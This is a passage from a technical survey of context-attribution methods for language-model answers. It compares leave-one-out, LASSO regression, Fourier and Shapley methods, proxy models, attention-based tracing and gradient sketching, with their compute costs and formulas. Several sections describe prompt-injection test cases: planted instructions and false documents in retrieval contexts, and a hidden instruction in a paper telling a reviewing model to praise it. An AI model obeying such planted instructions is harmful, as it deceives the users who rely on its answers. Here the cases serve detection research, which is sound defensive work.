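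The first term measures how badly the formula predicts the recorded log-odds. The second penalizes large weights and sets most to exactly zero. This form of regression is called the LASSO, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues use $\lambda=0.01$ throughout.

A sum of document effects suits log-odds better than probabilities, because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer's log-odds are −12 without any documents and each of five documents adds 3. The answer then has a probability of 95 percent with all five documents, 50 percent with four and 5 percent with three. The probabilities make it seem that nearly all the documents are needed together, but each one adds the same amount to the log-odds regardless of the others, so a linear formula fits the log-odds exactly.

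In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 calls were enough to fit the formula. Two sentences received most of the weight. Across further random removals, the log-odds formed four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing these two sentences. Removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each one alone.

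Each call contains half of the documents on average. For 200 documents, 32 calls therefore process about 3,200 documents in total, compared with 39,800 for leave-one-out. All 32 calls can run in parallel, and the same calls work for every sentence of a long response.

### The benchmarks of 2024

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite in 2024 on answers from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, TyDi QA (questions about a whole Wikipedia article) and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarize). They compared it with leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients, and similarity in meaning between each source and the answer. With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat all four on the top-$k$ log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score. Making 64 to 256 calls could improve the results further. A smaller test with Llama-3-70B also favoured ContextCite.

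Of the three datasets, only TyDi QA shows a large saving in calls. Its contexts average 166 sentences, so it tests whether 32 calls can replace many more. The news articles average 32 sentences and the HotpotQA contexts 42, so leave-one-out would have taken about as many calls as ContextCite. On these shorter contexts, ContextCite saves mainly by processing half as much text per call.

### Why a few sources need only a few calls

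Ordinary regression needs at least one call per unknown, or 201 calls for 200 documents and a constant. LASSO can use fewer because most of the weights are zero.

To see why, suppose the log-odds are exactly additive and a wrong formula gives some document a different weight than the correct formula does. For any subset of the other documents, the two formulas can agree when this document is present or when it is absent, but not both. Each call includes the document with probability 1/2, so it has at least a 1/2 chance of exposing the wrong formula. The probability that $m$ calls all fail to expose it is at most $2^{-m}$.

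If there were one possible formula for each of the 2.5 billion sets of five documents among 200, the chance that any wrong formula remains after 40 calls would be at most 0.23 percent. In general, there are at most $(en/k)^k$ sets of $k$ documents, so the number of calls needed grows with the logarithm of this number, which is of order $k\log(n/k)$. Unknown weights increase the number of calls only by a constant factor.

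Doubling the context from 200 to 400 documents therefore adds only about 5 calls in this calculation, while doubling the number of sources from 5 to 10 adds about 23.

Trying billions of formulas is impractical, so LASSO replaces this search with a problem a computer can solve quickly. It works well here because the investigator controls the removals. When each document is present or absent independently of the others, the regression can usually separate their effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem for this setting and state the number of calls as $O(k\log n)$, which is the same order when $k$ is much smaller than $n$.

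The guarantee assumes that the log-odds are a sum of separate effects, that only $k$ of these effects are nonzero, and that the noise is small compared with the smallest effect worth finding. It also does not specify the constant. Experiments found that 32 calls were enough, but a context with more sources may need more.

The evidence for sparsity is also incomplete. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it alone changed the probability of the answer by at least a factor of two. They found few such sentences, even in long contexts. But this test misses sentences that repeat each other, so some contexts may have more sources than they counted.

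### The limit of one call in 32

Additivity fails most clearly when the answer appears only if five documents are all present. With an exact-match indicator, the investigator gets a positive result only when all five survive the random removal. This happens with probability

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^5=\tfrac1{32}.$$

In 32 calls, all five sources are kept together once on average, and there is a 36 percent chance that they never are. In that case every result is the same, and the regression can't identify any sources. One positive result narrows the search only to the 100 or so documents kept in that call, about 95 of which are irrelevant. Each further positive result rules out about half of the irrelevant documents that remain. It takes about eight positive results, or 256 calls, to leave fewer than one irrelevant document on average, whereas leave-one-out finds all five sources in 200 calls.

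Even an analysis that also uses the negative results needs at least about 156 calls to identify the sources reliably from random half-removals. A yes/no result that is positive once in 32 calls carries only 0.20 bits of information, and identifying five documents among 200 takes 31.2 bits.

The same limit applies when the context contains five copies of a source, each sufficient to produce the answer. The answer disappears only when all five are removed, which again happens on average once in 32 calls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding out a few calls to check whether the formula predicts their results.

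Two copies are much less of a problem. In the *Andor* context, the answer has log-odds of about −4.6 without either document, 2.9 with one and 3.9 with both. Adding a document raises the log-odds by 7.5 if the other is absent and by 0.9 if it is present. With enough random half-removals and no penalty, regression gives each document the average of these two effects, about 4.2, whereas leave-one-out measures only the 0.9.

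Keeping a different share of the documents also helps. If an investigator knows that the answer needs five documents together, each call should keep about 87 percent of the context, because all five then survive about half the time. For five copies, it should keep about 13 percent. When the pattern is unknown, the investigator can draw a new share between 0 and 1 for every call. All five documents then survive with probability

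$$\int_0^1 q^5\,dq=\tfrac16,$$

and all five vanish with the same probability. The minimum number of calls for either pattern falls from about 156 to 90.

This limit does not apply to the earlier example in which each document adds 3 to the log-odds. There, every call shows the effect of the documents it kept, even if the model would not generate the answer. Regression loses much of this advantage with black-box access.

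### Fitting interactions

Instead of a sum of separate effects, the surrogate model can include an effect for each set of documents:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}a(T).$$

The numbers $a(T)$ are the Möbius coefficients of the value function. If the answer needs five documents together, only the coefficient of that set is nonzero, and it equals 1. If either of two documents is enough, the nonzero coefficients are 1 for each document alone and −1 for the pair, which corrects for counting the effect twice. If any one of five copies is enough, 31 coefficients are nonzero, so a pattern that is simple to describe can need many terms.

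A coefficient contributes to a call exactly when the call removes none of the documents in that coefficient's set. So finding those documents is a group-testing problem, at least when one coefficient dominates.

A 2024 algorithm by Kang and others exploits the sparsity of Möbius coefficients. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) explains that this algorithm is efficient in theory but fails in practice because it amplifies noise. For example, the Möbius coefficient of a set of five documents is an alternating sum of 32 values of $v$. If each value has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the coefficient has noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{32}\,\sigma$, or about $5.7\sigma$.

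SPEX uses Fourier coefficients instead:

$$F(T)=\frac1{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq D}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}v(S).$$

This is an average over contexts with changing signs, so random errors tend to cancel. SPEX assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that these belong to small sets. It finds them in four steps:

1. Link each document to a random selection of eight on/off switches, and keep the document when an odd number of its switches are on. The $2^8=256$ settings give 256 contexts.
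2. Combine the 256 results into 256 totals, each of which adds up the coefficients of different sets. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one of them.
3. Repeat the calls with the presence of certain documents reversed. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of those documents. An error-correcting code determines which documents to reverse, so that the pattern of signs identifies the set.
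4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other totals, which may then reveal further ones.

SPEX does this with three independent ways of linking documents to switches. It needs about $3\cdot2^8\cdot5\log n$ calls for $n$ documents, where the 5 is roughly the size of the largest set it can identify. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a count of about 20,000 calls for 100 documents. The count is only about 15 percent higher for 200 documents.

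Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, HotpotQA and DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph. SPEX predicted the effect of random removals up to 20 percent better than methods that give each document or word a single score. On HotpotQA, the interactions it found also agreed with the sentences that human annotators marked as necessary.

ProxySPEX needs fewer calls because it also assumes that when a set of documents has a large Fourier coefficient, the sets formed by removing one of its documents usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. On average, more than 80 percent of these smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

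Gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX fits them to random half-removals and then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees without further model calls. About 200 coefficients are enough to preserve their accuracy. The number of calls is between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$:

| Method, for 200 documents | Calls | Documents processed |
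|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 | 3,200 |
| Leave-one-out | 200 | 39,800 |
| ProxySPEX | 3,100–12,200 | 310,000–1.2 million |
| SPEX | about 23,000 | about 2.3 million |

ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX on film reviews and image captions with about a tenth of the calls, though the models there were much smaller than the ones that answer questions from long contexts. Butler and colleagues also compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, using the same number of calls, on four datasets, including HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences with Llama-3.1-8B. ProxySPEX predicted the effects of removals 15 to 25 percent better on average, and its advantage grew with the number of calls, while LASSO stopped improving. Removing the text it selected also changed the output over 20 percent more than removing LASSO's selection. With the same number of calls, SPEX beat LASSO only on film reviews.

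The plateau is good evidence that a linear formula misses real interactions. But even the smallest ProxySPEX budget is 15 times the number of calls leave-one-out needs for 200 documents. ProxySPEX makes sense for someone who needs to know how documents interact, but much less for someone who only needs a list of likely sources.

The assumption about smaller sets can also fail. If one document doubles all prices and another halves them, the original answer appears when both are present or both are absent. Neither document has any effect when averaged over the presence and absence of the other, so LASSO gives both a weight near zero. A boosted tree chooses one document at a time, and choosing either of these first barely improves its fit. SPEX can find the pair because it does not require single documents to have large coefficients, and leave-one-out finds both in 200 calls.

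### Choosing removals from earlier results

ContextCite chooses all its removals in advance. CAMAB, the method of Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, chooses each one in light of the results so far. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown pay-offs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Here the options are subsets of the context, and the pay-off is the average log-probability of the answer's $T$ tokens:

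$$V(S)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\log P(r_t\mid Q,S,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}),$$

where $Q$ is the question and $r_t$ is token $t$ of the original answer.

CAMAB also assumes that the documents' effects add up. It uses Linear Thompson Sampling, starting with a normal distribution over the documents' weights in which each weight has mean 0 and variance 1. Before each call, it draws one weight per document from this distribution and keeps the documents whose drawn weights are positive. It then scores the answer and updates the distribution. The final means are the documents' scores.

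CAMAB's first call keeps each document with probability one half, as in ContextCite. Later calls keep documents that have helped, drop those that have hurt, and include those with uncertain weights only some of the time. This should help when documents depend on each other, because a source that has helped stays in the context while the documents it may depend on vary. But if five documents have no effect until all are present, CAMAB can't use the early results to decide which of them to keep.

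Copies are likely to cause a different problem. Once CAMAB reliably keeps the honest page about *Andor*, adding the injected instruction raises the answer's probability only from 0.95 to 0.98, so further calls reveal little about the instruction. Thompson sampling favors contexts that already make the answer likely, and a second sufficient document is hard to detect in those contexts.

Pan and colleagues tested CAMAB with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, CNN DailyMail and TyDi QA. Their main comparison is with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by a regression that gives most weight to contexts with nearly all or nearly none of the documents. The table shows how far the average log-probability fell on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B after removing the three highest-ranked sentences:

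| Calls | CAMAB | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.362 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| 60 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

Pan and colleagues claim up to 30 percent fewer calls at equal or better quality. The table fits this claim, since CAMAB does slightly better with 40 calls than Kernel SHAP with 60. But at 100 calls Kernel SHAP overtakes it, both in the table and when five sentences are removed. CAMAB stays ahead on the second measure, which compares the meaning of the regenerated answer with that of the original. On news summaries with Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were nearly equal from 40 calls on.

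In one test, Pan and colleagues compared the rankings from CAMAB and Kernel SHAP with the supporting sentences that human annotators had marked in 200 HotpotQA examples. The highest-ranked sentence was one of these in 78 percent of cases for CAMAB and 68 percent for Kernel SHAP. Each method made 40 calls on contexts of at most 40 sentences, which is enough to remove every sentence once, but the comparison didn't include leave-one-out. The results show that CAMAB uses a small number of calls better than Kernel SHAP does, but not that it can replace a much larger number of calls in a long context.

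ContextCite did worse than both methods in most of these tests. By contrast, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that ContextCite's uniform sampling identified more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few calls. The set-ups differ, because Pan and colleagues ran ContextCite on log-odds on their own server and gave the other two methods average log-probabilities from a commercial service. They suggest that ContextCite did worse because LASSO needs more calls. But going from 20 to 60 calls barely improved ContextCite on HotpotQA, so the cause may be something else, perhaps the size of the penalty. It is still unclear which way of sampling works better with few calls.

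Pan and colleagues also argue that CAMAB captures interactions through its precision matrix, which describes how certain the weights are and how they are correlated. But CAMAB updates this matrix using only which documents were in each context. The scores affect it only by changing which documents CAMAB keeps next. A correlation between two documents' weights is therefore weak evidence that the documents interact.

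Choosing contexts adaptively also takes time. CAMAB needs each result before it can choose the next context, and 100 calls took about 34 seconds per question on HotpotQA. With ContextCite, an investigator who can run calls in parallel waits only about as long as one call takes.

### Shapley values for small retrieved sets

A search step often returns only five or ten documents, few enough to estimate Shapley values directly. The exact values for eight documents require 255 non-empty subsets. Cluster Shapley, which Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, propose for paying the authors of source documents, reduces this number by pooling similar documents:

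1. Convert each document to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Group the documents so that no two in a group are further apart than a chosen distance $\epsilon$.
3. Compute the exact Shapley value of each group, and divide it equally among the group's documents.

With $m$ groups, this takes $2^m-1$ subsets, so pooling eight documents into six groups lowers the number from 255 to 63. When the group values are exact, the only error comes from pooling documents and dividing each group's value equally among its documents, and it disappears when every document has its own group. If there are still too many groups, one can estimate their values from random orders, which adds sampling error.

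Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the method on 48 questions about Amazon products, each with eight customer reviews. GPT-4o summarized every subset of the reviews and then rated each summary from 0 to 10 for how much relevant information it contained. Computing the exact values cost about $1.30 per question.

| Method | Average error | Share of the 255 subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Credit in proportion to relevance | 32% | 0 |
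| Cluster Shapley, $\epsilon=0.70$ | 26% | 2% |
| Cluster Shapley, $\epsilon=0.50$ | 21% | 18% |
| Cluster Shapley, $\epsilon=0.20$ | 12% | 60% |

For small budgets, Cluster Shapley had roughly half the error of random orders and Kernel SHAP, but the advantage disappeared above 150 subsets. The value function also measures the quality of a new summary, while context attribution is about finding what made the model give its original answer. A review that added a false claim to the summary could be a true source and still receive a low value.

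Pooling could still make regression more effective. If five passages are near-identical copies, treating them as one unit means that a random removal drops all five half the time instead of once in 32 times. This helps only when the passages have similar wording, and the honest page and the injected instruction about *Andor* don't. Pooling may also group two pages that differ only in the release date and give them equal credit for an answer that only one of them supports.

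*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule of $\min(2^n,10n)$ calls for $n$ documents, which gives exact values for up to five documents and estimates for more. Ten documents take 100 calls instead of 1,024. The method pairs each random subset of documents with its complement, so each document appears in exactly one of the two. It then runs Kernel SHAP on 200 random selections of the stored results and averages the estimates, which requires no further model calls.

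This averaging brought the estimates closer to the exact Shapley values than a single run of Kernel SHAP did. But Randl and colleagues made the comparison with only five documents per question, where computing the exact values takes 32 calls. It is still unknown how accurate the estimates are with 100 calls for ten documents, or 2,000 calls for 200. Their main experiments with ten documents do support sparsity, because the models typically relied on a few documents and the others scored close to zero.

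### Finding only the highest Shapley values

An investigator needs to find the documents with the highest Shapley values, and the exact values matter little. Suppose five sources have a value of 1/5 each and the other 195 documents have a value of 0. If every estimate is off by less than 0.1, the five sources still rank above the rest.

The Monte Carlo bound of Ye and Yoganarasimhan shows how much this saves. If adding a document changes $v$ by an amount within a range of 1, the number of random orders that guarantees errors below $\epsilon$ for all $n$ documents with probability $1-\eta$ is

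$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2n/\eta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$, 200 documents need about 450 orders, or 90,000 calls at 200 calls per order. Errors below 0.01 would take 100 times as many. The bound is pessimistic because it covers every value function with this range.

Most calls within an order also add no information. Truncated Monte Carlo, one of the methods in Ye and Yoganarasimhan's comparison, stops working through an order once the value is close to its maximum. With five copies among 200 documents, the first copy is at position 34 on average, and all later calls are unnecessary. Truncation saves far fewer calls when the answer depends on five documents together, because the last of them is at position 168 on average.

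A larger reduction in calls is possible when $v$ is a monotone exact-match indicator. Adding documents to the context in random order then changes $v$ from 0 to 1 exactly once, and the document that causes the change gets all the credit for that order. Binary splitting finds this document in 8 calls instead of 200, so twenty orders take 160 calls instead of 4,000 and estimate the same Shapley values. If there are five sources, either all necessary or each sufficient alone, each has a 1.2 percent chance of never receiving credit, so the procedure finds all five about 94 percent of the time. It doesn't require knowing which case applies or how many sources there are.

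A false result affects only the order in which it occurs. Even if each call is wrong with probability 0.1, each of the five sources should receive credit three or four times in 40 orders (320 calls), while most of the wrong credits are spread across the other 195 documents. If the pattern is not monotone, the answer can change several times within an order, and binary splitting finds only one of those changes. The counts then no longer estimate Shapley values, but a document credited in an order with no false results did change the answer in at least one context.

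## Can model internals or a smaller model replace most of the calls?

The methods so far get only a score or a new answer from each model call, and even binary splitting in random orders takes 160 calls for 200 documents. A smaller model can run these calls with a fraction of the compute. The large model also computes many intermediate values in each call, and some of them may indicate which documents it relies on.

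The methods an investigator can use depend on their access to the large model. Using a smaller model requires only the text of the large model's answer. To reuse the large model's intermediate results or read its attention weights, the investigator must run it on their own hardware. Gradient methods also require differentiating the model, which takes more time and memory.

### Scoring the answer with a smaller model

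AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, can use a proxy model, a smaller language model whose scores stand in for those of the model under study. The large model writes the answer. The proxy then processes the context with one document removed, and the investigator records the probability it assigns to that answer. The proxy only has to assign the answer a lower probability when a true source is missing, even if it couldn't write the answer itself.

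If the large model has $P$ parameters and the proxy has $P'$, leave-one-out with the proxy takes $2P'T\,n(n-1)$ operations. The speed-up is therefore

$$\frac{P}{P'}.$$

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 is 8.75 times the size of a proxy with 8 billion parameters and 70 times the size of one with 1 billion. On HotpotQA, the proxies' leave-one-out scores correlated with the large model's at 0.94 and 0.88 respectively. Going from 8 billion parameters to 1 billion therefore saves another factor of eight and reduces agreement only slightly.

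The proxy is likely to be wrong when the two models differ in knowledge or ability. For example, if the large model can identify which version of pandas a function works in without the documentation passage, but the proxy can't, removing the passage lowers the proxy's probability for the answer a lot and the large model's hardly at all. Conversely, a proxy that can't combine the two statements about Alice, Bob and Charlie may show no drop when one statement is missing.

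Liu and colleagues recommend a proxy from the same model family, or one trained on the large model's outputs. When they used Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B as a proxy for the large Llama model, the method still worked, but agreement was somewhat lower. Someone who studies a closed model usually has to accept this lower agreement, because the smaller models in its family are closed too.

### Rescoring the best candidates with the large model

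Proxy pruning uses the small model only to narrow the search:

1. Compute the leave-one-out score of every document with the proxy.
2. Keep the fraction $\alpha$ of documents with the highest scores and join them into a shorter context.
3. Compute the leave-one-out scores of these documents with the large model.

The proxy's calls take $2P'T\,n(n-1)$ operations and the large model's take $2PT\,\alpha n(\alpha n-1)$, so the speed-up over ordinary leave-one-out is

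$$\frac{n-1}{\left(\alpha^2+\frac{P'}{P}\right)n-\alpha-\frac{P'}{P}}.$$

With 200 documents and the 8-billion-parameter proxy, keeping 10 documents gives a speed-up of 8.6, almost as much as using the proxy alone, because the large model then makes only 10 calls, each on nine documents. Keeping half of the documents gives a speed-up of 2.8. Even if the proxy took no compute, the speed-up would not exceed about 4, because the large model would still make half of the calls, each on half of the context.

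To measure what pruning loses, Liu and colleagues identified the influential sentences by applying a statistical outlier test to the large model's leave-one-out scores. On HotpotQA, keeping the half of the context that the proxy ranked highest preserved 90 percent of these influential sentences. Keeping only the top 10 sentences, out of 41 on average, preserved 85 percent with the 8-billion-parameter proxy. By the formula, keeping 10 is about twice as fast as keeping half, so it seems the better choice.

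The two figures also suggest that most of the lost sentences are far down the proxy's ranking, because keeping twice as many sentences recovers only about a third of them. A slightly larger $\alpha$ therefore does little to protect against a proxy that misjudges a document. Both figures exclude sources that leave-one-out itself can't detect, such as duplicates.

### Storing keys and values

For every token, each layer of the model computes two vectors, a key and a value, through which later tokens draw information from it. They depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it. Removing document $i$ therefore leaves the keys and values of documents 1 to $i-1$ unchanged. If the investigator has stored them from the run on the full context, the model only has to process the $n-i$ documents that follow. The total for leave-one-out is

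$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}2PT(n-i)=PT\,n(n-1),$$

which is half of the usual amount. For 200 documents, the model processes 19,900 documents instead of 39,800. The scores stay the same apart from small rounding errors. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, caching made leave-one-out about 1.6 times as fast, and they recommend always using it.

Caching helps much less with other tests. If each document has a one-half chance of being removed, only one document on average comes before the first gap, so almost nothing from the full run can be reused. A single-document score can't reuse anything from that run, because the stored values for document 137 also depend on the 136 documents before it.

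### What a 300-fold speed-up costs in accuracy

AttriBoT can combine its hierarchical step with a proxy model and caching. The hierarchical step gave a speed-up of about 4.5 for an article of ten paragraphs. Multiplying this by 70 for the smallest Llama proxy and by 1.6 for caching gives roughly 500. Liu and colleagues report a total speed-up of more than 300, which makes finding the sources about 30 times as fast as generating the answer.

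The accuracy measure is mean average precision. Average precision is calculated by finding, for each influential sentence, the share of sentences ranked at or above it that are influential, then averaging these shares. If a method ranks the only two influential sentences first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 1/2, so the average precision is 0.75.

On HotpotQA, a 300-fold speed-up lowered this measure by only 10 percent compared with exact leave-one-out. But the measure is based on sentences that human annotators marked as important. Liu and colleagues note that AttriBoT agreed less well with the large model's own scores. Those scores are the better standard for finding causes, because a small model may respond to the sentences that state the answer, as an annotator would, even if the large model relied on something else.

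AttriBoT matched the large model's leave-one-out scores as well as ContextCite did, with orders of magnitude less compute. This comparison favours AttriBoT, because ContextCite doesn't try to reproduce leave-one-out. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the large model, AttriBoT clearly beat every competitor except the average of the model's attention weights, which takes a single pass.

### Averaging attention weights

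A model's layers contain many attention heads. For each token it processes, a head computes a query vector $q$ and compares it with the keys $h_1,\dots,h_N$ of the tokens so far. It then divides a total weight of 1 among them:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{\langle q,h_j\rangle/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\langle q,h_i\rangle/\sqrt d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. A high weight means that the head takes much of its information from token $j$. The model computes these weights anyway, so one pass over the context and the answer gives a score for all 200 documents.

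The simplest score averages the weights over all heads, all tokens of the answer and all tokens of the document. Wang and colleagues identify two weaknesses in it. Most of the attention that a passage receives goes to a few of its tokens, often full stops, so averaging over all tokens adds noise. Documents that each suffice for the answer also dilute one another's scores. AttnTrace, their method, changes the average in two ways:

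1. Draw a random 40 percent of the documents.
2. Run the model on this sample and the original answer, and average the attention weights of the five tokens with the highest weights in each document.
3. Repeat this 30 times and average each document's scores, counting 0 for every sample that left it out.

For 200 documents, this takes 30 calls on 80 documents each, or 2,400 documents in total, which is 12 times as many as in one pass over the full context. The measured time on MuSiQue was about 10 times as long.

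Counting absences as 0 adds some randomness to the scores. Each document appears in 12 samples on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so its score varies by about 22 percent by chance. This hardly matters when a source receives many times as much attention as an irrelevant document, but it could change the order of documents with similar scores. Averaging each document's score over only the samples that contain it would avoid this.

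Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for sampling. If $m$ tokens have identical keys, a head must give them equal weights, so none can receive more than $1/m$. They prove a similar limit for keys that are close together. If five documents each contain one token with the same key, the limit is 0.2 in the full context but averages about 0.46 across the samples that contain a given one of those documents.

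But a higher limit doesn't by itself improve the ranking, because if the query and the keys stay the same, removing documents multiplies all the remaining weights in a head by the same factor. Wang and colleagues' ablations provide a better argument for sampling. Precision and recall were higher with moderately sized samples than with the full context, and averaging the top 5 to 10 tokens worked best.

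### AttnTrace compared with removals

With five planted instructions in each MuSiQue context, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.81, compared with 0.94 and 0.77 for TracLLM. AttnTrace took 22 seconds per answer, while TracLLM took 404 seconds. The gap in accuracy was larger on HotpotQA, where AttnTrace found 95 percent of the false documents planted among 50 passages and TracLLM found 80 percent.

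AttnTrace also works when two planted texts are effective only together. When the pairs were instructions, AttnTrace and TracLLM each found 98 percent of the texts. When the pairs relied on false information, AttnTrace found 99 percent and TracLLM 91 percent. AttnTrace doesn't need to search through combinations, because the model processes both texts in the same pass whenever a sample contains them.

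The texts that AttnTrace found affected the output. With three planted instructions per context, removing the five highest-scoring passages lowered the attack's success rate from 77 to 1 percent. These results don't show that attention weights measure influence in general.

For closed models, AttnTrace uses the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B instead of the model's own. When the context contained three planted instructions, it found 92 percent of the planted passages behind answers from GPT-5 and 87 percent for Claude Haiku 3. In another test, GPT-4o-mini reviewed a paper of 18,350 words that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. AttnTrace took 36 seconds and ranked the 100-word segment with the instruction first.

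A smaller model from another family can therefore replace a closed one for this purpose. But planted instructions are an easy case, because most models that follow instructions will probably attend to them. Llama-3.1-8B is less certain to attend to the same ordinary passages as a much larger model.

### Learning which attention heads to use

Attention heads do different things, so giving all of them equal weight may be wasteful. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head gives high weights to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others give high weights to seemingly unrelated words.

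Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. The score of document $i$ is

$$w_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(i),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the total weight that the head gives to the document's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, AT2 removes random halves of the context, as ContextCite does, and records the log-odds of the answer. It then adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining documents correlate as closely as possible with these log-odds. ContextCite fits new document weights for every answer, while AT2 learns its coefficients once and applies them to all later answers from the same model.

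Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which takes 64,000 model calls. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as one ordinary pass, even if the attention weights have to be recomputed. Training saves calls after 2,000 answers compared with making 32 calls per answer, or after 320 answers compared with leave-one-out on 200 documents. The token savings begin much sooner, because the general training set contained only prompts of up to 10,000 characters, less than a tenth of the length of 200 passages. Training is not worthwhile for a single suspicious answer.

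Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with regression fitted to 32 to 256 removals per answer. They used news summaries and three sets of questions, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. On both the top-5 log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score, AT2 performed about as well as regression with many removals. It also did well on Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average of the attention weights did poorly. Training AT2 on general instructions worked nearly as well as training it on the task being tested. AT2 also traced the final answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to sentences in the model's reasoning.

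AT2's results are less favourable on planted documents. In tests by Wang and colleagues, AT2 raised the precision of average attention from 0.77 to 0.87 on MuSiQue, but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.66 for false documents in NQ. They suggest that different tasks depend on different heads. If so, coefficients learned from ordinary questions may fail on an attack, and an investigator should test AT2 on planted examples first. Like regression, AT2's training also has difficulty when the context contains several copies of a source.

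The following table compares how much computation these methods need when a 70-billion-parameter model has answered from 200 documents. It expresses the proxy's computation as the number of documents the large model could process with the same amount.

| Method | Access to the large model | Documents processed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Token probabilities | 39,800 |
| Leave-one-out with stored keys and values | Token probabilities and cache | 19,900 |
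| Proxy pruning, 8 billion parameters, 10 kept | Token probabilities | about 4,640 |
| Leave-one-out with the proxy alone | Text of the answer | about 4,550 |
| ContextCite, 32 calls | Token probabilities | 3,200 |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights | 2,400 |
| AT2, after training | Attention weights | under 100 |

### Why raw gradients do badly on long contexts

A gradient measures how fast the log-probability of the answer changes when the vectors that represent the input tokens change slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient for every token. A common score for a document is the sum of the sizes of its tokens' gradients.

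On MuSiQue, only 6 percent of the passages that Wang and colleagues selected using gradients were planted, about as many as random choice would give. They attribute this to noise, which is worse in long contexts. Gradient sizes are never negative, so small irrelevant effects add up instead of cancelling. A longer context also contains more irrelevant passages that can score high by chance.

A gradient also describes the effect of a small change, whereas removing a document is a large one. Suppose that gradually suppressing a document lowers the log-odds of the answer steadily from 6 to −6, so that the answer's log-probability falls by 6.0. With the full context, the answer has a probability of 0.998, and slightly suppressing the document barely changes it. Extrapolating from the gradient there predicts a fall of only 0.03. The gradient score can therefore be lowest when the model is most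 certain of its answer.

### Estimating the higher-order effects

A Taylor series corrects the gradient by adding higher-order terms. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate these terms for all documents at once. Let $w_i$ be the degree to which document $i$ is suppressed, from 0 to 1, and let $\varphi(w)$ be the log-probability of the original answer. The full context corresponds to $\varphi(0)$, and the context without document $i$ corresponds to $\varphi(e_i)$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The series is

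$$\varphi(e_i)=\varphi(0)+\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial w_i}(0)+A_{ii}+\text{higher-order terms},$$

where $A$ is the matrix of second-order coefficients. One gradient gives the first two terms for every document. For 200 documents, $A$ has 40,000 entries and its third-order counterpart has 8 million, but leave-one-out needs only one entry per document from each.

The algorithm estimates these entries from random directions, a technique called sketching. For the second-order terms, it works like this:

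1. Draw a random number $g_j$ for each document, with mean 0 and mean square 1.
2. Compute how fast the gradient changes when $w$ moves from 0 in the direction $g$. Half of this rate of change is the vector $Ag$.
3. Multiply entry $i$ of this vector by $g_i$, which gives

$$g_i(Ag)_i=A_{ii}g_i^2+\sum_{j\ne i}A_{ij}g_ig_j.$$

On average, $g_i^2$ is 1 and $g_ig_j$ is 0, so averaging over many directions leaves $A_{ii}$. Liaw and colleagues extend this approach to the higher-order terms by using complex random numbers. One pass gives the terms of every order up to a chosen limit.

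The noise in the estimate for document $i$ comes mainly from the entries $A_{ij}$, which describe its interactions with other documents. The algorithm estimates this noise for each document from the same random directions. It then evaluates the few documents with the noisiest estimates exactly, by suppressing each one completely.

### The stability condition and the number of evaluations

This works with few directions only if the higher-order terms are small enough. Liaw and colleagues assume a condition called stability. Let $T^{(r)}$ contain all coefficients of order $r$, and let $\|T^{(r)}\|_F$ be the square root of the sum of their squares. The function is stable if, for every $B>0$ and every $r\ge1$,

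$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F\le\frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r},$$

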